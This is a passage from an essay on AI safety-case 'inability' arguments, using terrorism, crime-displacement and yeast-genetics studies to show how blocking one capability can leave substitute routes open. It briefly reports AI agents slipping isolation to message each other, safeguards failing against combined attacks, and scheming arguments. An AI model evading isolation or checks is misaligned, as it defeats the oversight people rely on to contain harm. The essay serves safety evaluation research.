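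After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, all rose. Enders and Sandler found a similar shift after the United States fortified its embassies, with fewer barricade missions and more assassinations in the long run. Some types of attack were complements, meaning they rose and fell together, so closing one route could also reduce the use of another.

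According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a later review, is roughly consistent with that. It searched more than 20,000 studies and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism programmes, five of which dealt with airport security. In the pooled results of those five, as reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, tighter security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant.

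CrimeSolutions rates airport metal detectors as promising because it judges them by their effect on hijackings. A count of all attacks would not clearly show that they worked. AI evaluators must also choose whether to measure the targeted ability or the harm itself, because a safeguard can lower a model's score on the ability it was meant to remove without changing the chance of the harm.

The pooled figures are less reliable than they look. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely examine the same events, and Enders and Sandler wrote several of the studies. The studies had no comparison group of terrorists who faced no metal detectors. A total that isn't significantly different from zero could still reflect a moderate fall or rise, so it can't prove that substitution was complete. The studies also count a kidnapping and the hijacking of a full aeroplane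 as one attack each, although they do different amounts of harm.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, returned to the question with a newer database. They followed groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, to see more directly whether the same people changed their methods. The results were mixed across types of attack, targets and weapons. There was some displacement, but some attacks that the detectors did nothing to prevent also became rarer. Hsu and Apel note that research on preventing ordinary crime had long found that displacement was far from inevitable.

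Attackers can also change where they attack instead of how. By Sandler's count, none of the world's 426 transnational terrorist attacks in 2000 took place on American soil, but 200 were against American interests elsewhere. The detectors had not closed the original route for good either, as four hijackings in September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people.

The evidence applies best to deliberate misuse of AI by an organised group. Such a group has a lasting aim, knows several methods and is able to switch between them, and the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy rests on the same assumptions. A model that pursued a harmful aim of its own might resemble such a group. But a metal detector obstructs only attacks that pass through an airport, while an ability such as planning is useful on many routes at once, so limiting it could obstruct more of them. Terrorists in 1973 could also turn to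 kidnapping because it was already a familiar method that worked. The alternative routes to a catastrophe that nobody has caused before may seem workable in theory but fail in practice.

### When crime doesn't move elsewhere

Criminologists long worried that preventing a crime in one place would simply move it to another. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested this in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They reviewed 102 evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier, for instance with better locks, street lighting or cameras. The evaluations allowed 574 separate checks for whether crime had moved, such as to another street, time of day or type of offence.

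Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of these checks. In 27% they found the reverse, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also fell somewhere the measure didn't cover. In 13 of the studies they could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime the measure prevented. Where crime moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measure still prevented crime overall.

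These figures may miss some displacement, because evaluators can find it only in the places and types of crime they check. A burglar who moves to the next street is easier to detect than one who takes up fraud in another city. Even so, only about a quarter of the checks found a clear shift, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that offenders usually find another way.

Differences in motive probably help explain the contrast with the first studies of metal detectors. Much ordinary crime depends on opportunity. Someone who takes an unlocked bicycle may walk past a locked one because they hadn't planned to steal a bicycle. A terrorist group with a political aim still has that aim when one method becomes harder. Offenders may also be unsure how far a new measure extends and avoid places it doesn't protect, which would explain why benefits spread.

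For AI, the closest parallel is casual misuse. A person who asks a chatbot for dangerous help in a moment of anger and doesn't get it may well drop the idea. Limits on one ability could prevent many harms of this kind, even though a determined person could get around them. Uncertainty about where the limits lie could also help, but not for long against anyone who can run an AI agent thousands of times and see what works. The crime studies also measure reductions in frequent, fairly small harms, and by that standard stopping nine attempts in ten is a success. It would not be enough for an inability argument, which has to rule out a rare and very large harm.

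### Yeast with one or two genes missing

Biologists have learned the most about which parts of a system can stand in for each other, because they can remove parts and see what happens. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. When researchers delete them one at a time, about 1,000 of the deletions kill the cell under standard laboratory conditions. The cell survives each of the other deletions, either because something else does the missing gene's job or because that job doesn't matter much when the cell is warm and well fed.

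For *A Global Genetic Interaction Network Maps a Wiring Diagram of Cellular Function* (2016), Michael Costanzo and colleagues built more than 23 million yeast strains, each with two altered genes, and measured how well the colonies grew. They used weakened versions of the essential genes, which a cell can't survive without.

To decide whether two genes interact, the researchers multiplied the effects of deleting each one separately. If one deletion reduces growth to 90% of normal and another reduces it to 80%, a cell with both deletions should grow at 72% if the genes don't interact. If it grows much worse than that, the genes have a *negative interaction*. The extreme case is *synthetic lethality*, where the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both.

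Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions and about 350,000 positive ones, in which the double mutant grew better than expected. If survival is the outcome and genes stand for capabilities, an essential gene is a blocking set by itself and a synthetic lethal pair is a blocking set of two. About one gene in six is essential and therefore a bottleneck. This suggests that a complex system can have parts with no substitute, but that a part that looks important may not be necessary.

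Although the total is large, only about 2.4% of the strains showed a negative interaction, and many of those interactions slow the cell down without killing it. Removing two parts at random will therefore usually fail to stop the system, just as denying recall and verification in the earlier four-capability example left a route open. But negative interactions were much more common between genes with related functions, so someone looking for a blocking set should start with abilities that do the same job, such as recall and search, which both supply facts.

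Some backups appear only when researchers remove three genes. For *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (2018), Elena Kuzmin and colleagues built about 200,000 yeast triple mutants. They estimated that yeast has about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene interactions, though the three-gene interactions are typically weaker. There are about 2,000 times as many possible triples as pairs, so a given triple is roughly 20 times less likely to interact than a given pair. Finding blocking sets by trial and error therefore soon becomes impractical as the sets get larger.

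Yeast is the best measured of the three outside cases, but it is also the least closely connected to AI. Evolution has favoured cells that survive damage, so yeast may have far more backups than a route to a catastrophe does. However, a yeast cell can't look up what it is missing, get outside help or learn a new skill. The share of bottlenecks in yeast could therefore be higher or lower than the share among dangerous AI capabilities, and can't serve as an estimate of it.

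The experimental design applies to AI models better than the numbers do. Developers can switch off a model's search engine, its notes or its ability to run code, alone and in pairs, and see which harmless test tasks it can still finish. With ten such components, there are only 45 pairs and 120 triples to test. However, developers can't cleanly delete an ability such as planning from a model.

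## Limits that allow for substitutes

A developer can strengthen a limit on a single capability in four ways. It can deny a whole blocking set, meaning a group of capabilities chosen so that every route needs at least one of them. It can limit a resource that every route uses. It can supply the model with substitutes and test whether it achieves the outcome itself. Or it can narrow its claim by stating the conditions and period for which the limit holds. These methods fail for different reasons, so combining them helps.

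### Denying a blocking set

In the earlier example with recall, search, planning and verification, a developer could rule out the outcome by showing that a model lacks both recall and search. Finding a set of capabilities like this is a *hitting set* problem, which involves choosing items so that every group on a list contains at least one of them. According to *Trust a Few* (2026), choosing defences that counter every attack in an attack tree is also a hitting set problem. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. But 20 capabilities have only about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

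The harder part is listing every route. An analyst writes the fault tree or attack tree, so the limits derived from it block only the routes the analyst thought of. For security protocols, *Trust a Few* uses a program that analyses the protocol itself, but nobody has a program that can search an AI model and its surroundings for routes to an epidemic.

Every denial in the set also has to hold. If a developer is 90% confident in each denial and they fail independently, it can be only 81% confident that two will both hold and 59% confident that five will. Small sets are therefore better, but they have to target abilities that appear in many routes to harm, and those abilities probably have many legitimate uses too. The attempt to deny both recall and search by combining filtering with circuit breaking failed against combined attacks.

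### Limiting a resource that every route uses

Routes that need different abilities may still share an input such as computing power or internet access. People outside the model can measure and cut off such a resource much more easily than an ability like planning. The resulting safety case is a control argument because it relies on restricting that resource.

Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a company allows each customer 100 attempts. A customer then has about a 10% chance of success, which rises to 86% with 20 accounts. If the next model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the company has to lower the limit to 10 attempts per customer to keep the chance at 10%. A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as models improve, even if everyone obeys it.

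The company must also control every source of the resource. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make as many attempts as their own hardware allows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. AI agents can also get around limits on their tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they found a way to exchange messages.

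### Testing for the outcome

The parents in the earlier example could have skipped the driving test and offered their daughter money to reach the next town by eight o'clock. She would have shown them the bus route even if they hadn't thought of it. Evaluators can similarly give a model, or a person using a model, a goal and the tools and helpers an attacker might have.

The tools a model is given can greatly change how it performs on a test. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

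Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because more training or a better harness might bring the ability out. To rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, and Barnett and Thiergart think they can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not states.

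Evaluators cannot start an epidemic to test whether someone could cause one, so they need a proxy task, such as making a harmless virus. A good proxy allows the shortcuts an attacker would have, such as outside help, which the laboratory trial with novices prohibited.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue from proxy tests that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They wrote the template at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and what is now AISI. It has four steps:

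1. The developer divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. It tests for the conventional ones and relies on monitoring after release to catch the novel ones.
2. It breaks conventional attacks down into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
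3. It chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, such as one set of capture-the-flag challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Experts or trials with people set the score that would mean the system had raised this attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. It tests the system on these tasks. For sophisticated attackers, it adds tools, a harness and further training until more effort brings little improvement.

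If the scores stay below the threshold, the developer concludes that the risk model is not a concern. Because the tests include tools and further training, the template accounts for many of the substitutes that a closed-book quiz leaves out.

A developer can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* requires it to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. This assumes that a system that can't do the easiest harmful things very likely can't do the harder ones.

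### When the harder task is easier for a model

That assumption is safe if the harder task needs at least as much of every ability as the easier one, but it can fail if the harder task needs more of one ability and less of another.

Suppose talking a help-desk worker into resetting a password over the phone takes 4 points of persuasion and 1 of programming, while finding an unknown flaw in server software takes 8 points of programming and no persuasion. More people could manage the phone call, so experts would probably rank it as easier. But a model with 9 points of programming and 2 of persuasion would find the flaw and fail at the phone call.

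Similarly, the novices in the trial found growing cells easier than assembling DNA, but the reverse may be true for a model with a robot.

Because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, the assumption is reasonable for a typical model, but not for one with unusually uneven abilities. The developer can allow for uneven models by testing the easiest task for each mix of abilities. In the example, neither task is easier in every respect, so the developer would test both.

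To do this for every harm, the developer would have to know all the relevant combinations of abilities. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for these safety cases. They also warn that scoring abilities separately can miss interactions between them.

### Raising one ability at a time

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method for finding dangerous combinations, which they call *bottleneck analysis*. Assessors take one aspect of a system, such as an ability, an area of knowledge or a tool. They imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. They then repeat this for the next aspect.

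This step can find any route for which the system lacks only one capability. Suppose a model in the four-capability example has only recall. Raising its planning opens the route {R, P}, so the assessors learn to watch planning. Raising search alone opens no route, because the model can neither plan nor verify. Raising verification alone also opens no route, because the model has no procedures to check. The assessors therefore miss {S, V}, which the developer might open by releasing a web browser and a testing tool in the same update.

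Bottleneck analysis can also miss how two moderate improvements compensate for each other. Suppose an outcome becomes possible when √(xy) reaches 1, where x and y are abilities that are both at 0.1 now and could plausibly reach 5 at most. Raising only one of them to 5 brings √(xy) to about 0.71, but raising both to 1, a fifth of the maximum, is enough.

Scientists who study how a computer model's inputs affect its output have long criticised changing one factor at a time. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, notes that this method can't detect interactions because it never varies two factors together. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) calculates how much the method leaves out. If each factor can vary between two extremes, the possible combinations form a cube, and changing one factor at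 a time from the centre never leaves the ball that just fits inside. The ball fills about half of the cube when there are three factors, but only a quarter of one percent when there are ten. Most of the volume outside the ball is towards the corners, where several factors are extreme at once.

Wisakanto and colleagues examine pairs of aspects in a separate step, although the lighter versions of their assessment omit it. For three or more aspects, they recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination. Their example is a system with advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access, which could plan attacks that no two of these would make possible. Bottleneck analysis would find this danger if a system already had two of the three, but not if it had only one.

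To test the premise that a capability is necessary for an outcome, assessors would have to keep only that capability low and raise everything else to its plausible maximum. If the system can still reach the outcome, the premise is false.

### Stating the conditions and an expiry date

A developer could also replace the claim that a model can't break into a company's network with a narrower one. It could say that the model failed all ten attempts to break into a named test network, with 50 million tokens per attempt, a web browser and coding tools but no human help, and that the result expires on 1 March. The statement should add that ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A claim about 1,000 attempts would need extrapolation, which would introduce the errors described earlier.

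Such a statement can be true even of a dangerous model, because attackers don't have to keep to the test conditions. It supports a safety argument only if the developer can enforce those conditions or show that likely attackers have no more resources than the test allowed.

The expiry date should depend on the safety margin and the pace of improvement. Suppose a harmful task costs eight times what an attacker can afford, and the cost halves every four months. The margin will be gone in a year. If the developer tests again after six months, the task will still cost 2.8 times what the attacker can afford.

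Progress is sometimes abrupt. The jump from 5% to 71% came from a single new harness, so the limit should also expire after events such as the release of a better harness or a new tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning and scaffolding change a system's risks, and that a company building on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Barnett and Thiergart write that a dangerous ability could appear between two scheduled tests, or at the same time as the weaker abilities that were supposed to give warning.

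An expiry date, like the one on Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

### Routes nobody listed

Whichever repair a developer chooses, it can estimate the risk only for the routes it knows about. The total risk has an upper limit:

total risk ≤ sum of the risks of the listed routes + probability that an unlisted route is open

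The sum may overstate the risk because two routes can be open at once. The last term is also based on the worst case, in which an open route will lead to the harm.

If the listed routes have a combined risk of 1% and there is a 5% chance that an unlisted route is open, the total risk is at most 6%. Better tests of the listed routes can lower only the 1%.

| Risk from listed routes | Chance that an unlisted route is open | Upper limit on total risk |
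|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |

Even if perfect tests showed that every listed route was closed, the upper limit on the risk would still be 5%, the chance of an unlisted route. The true risk might be lower, but the tests couldn't show that. Reducing the chance of an unlisted route to 2% achieves more than eliminating the risk from every listed one.

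Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophes. Such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

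The formula suggests two ways to reduce the 5%. One is to show that an open route would probably not be used. If an unlisted route led to the harm only one time in ten, it would add 0.5% to the total, and the upper limit would fall to 1.5%. Evidence for this would have to come from studying attackers and defences, not from testing the model.

The other way is to look for missing routes again. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose one red team lists 20 routes and a second, working separately, lists 12 of the same routes, or 60% of those known. If the second team also had a 60% chance of finding any open route that the first team missed, its failure to find one lowers the 5% to about 2%. But routes that one team misses are probably hard for the other to find too. If the second team had only a 10% chance of finding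 such a route, the 5% falls only to about 4.5%.

In the cyber template, monitoring is supposed to deal with attacks that nobody listed. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that a developer would detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on the developer detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the system down within one. It also depends on four assumptions that link these claims and their evidence. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of these seven parts.

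Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, although several different arguments for the same claim might help. They also found a circularity. If the monitoring might be too slow, the developer has to estimate how much damage a novel attack could do before anyone noticed, but the monitoring exists because nobody can foresee what such an attack would be like. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, to limit the damage from unpredicted attacks.

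### Making an attack more expensive

Limits on a single ability still have practical advantages. Evaluators can test them with a quiz in an afternoon, whereas the trial with novices took eight weeks. Outsiders with access to the model and the questions can check the result. These limits can also make an attack slower, more expensive or less reliable, even if they don't rule any attack out.

Computer security researchers have studied how to make attacks harder when defenders can't close every route. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. An intruder typically starts with one hijacked account and moves to more powerful ones. The defender can block only some of the connections that allow this, so it blocks those that make the intruder's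 shortest remaining path as long as possible, averaged over the possible starting points. A longer path takes more time and offers more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, for example, an intruder completes three steps 73% of the time but eight steps only 43% of the time.

The benefit of closing one route depends on the cost of the next. Suppose three routes to the same harm cost $10,000, $30,000 and $500,000. Closing the cheapest raises an attacker's cost to $30,000, and further restrictions on that route add nothing. If 100 would-be attackers can afford the first route, 40 the second and two the third, closing the first stops 60 of them. Closing the second as well would stop another 38.

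Stopping 60 out of 100 attackers could be enough for credit card fraud, but for an engineered epidemic even two getting through would be too many. Making an attack harder can still help against a determined group if defenders use the delay, for instance to fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it.

A limit on one ability can also serve as a quick first check if the model fails even the easiest harmful tasks by a wide margin and nobody has deliberately removed any of its abilities. The AI Security Institute considers its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as scores approach the danger thresholds. The developer should then run the more demanding test of the outcome and, as the institute recommends, add other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.
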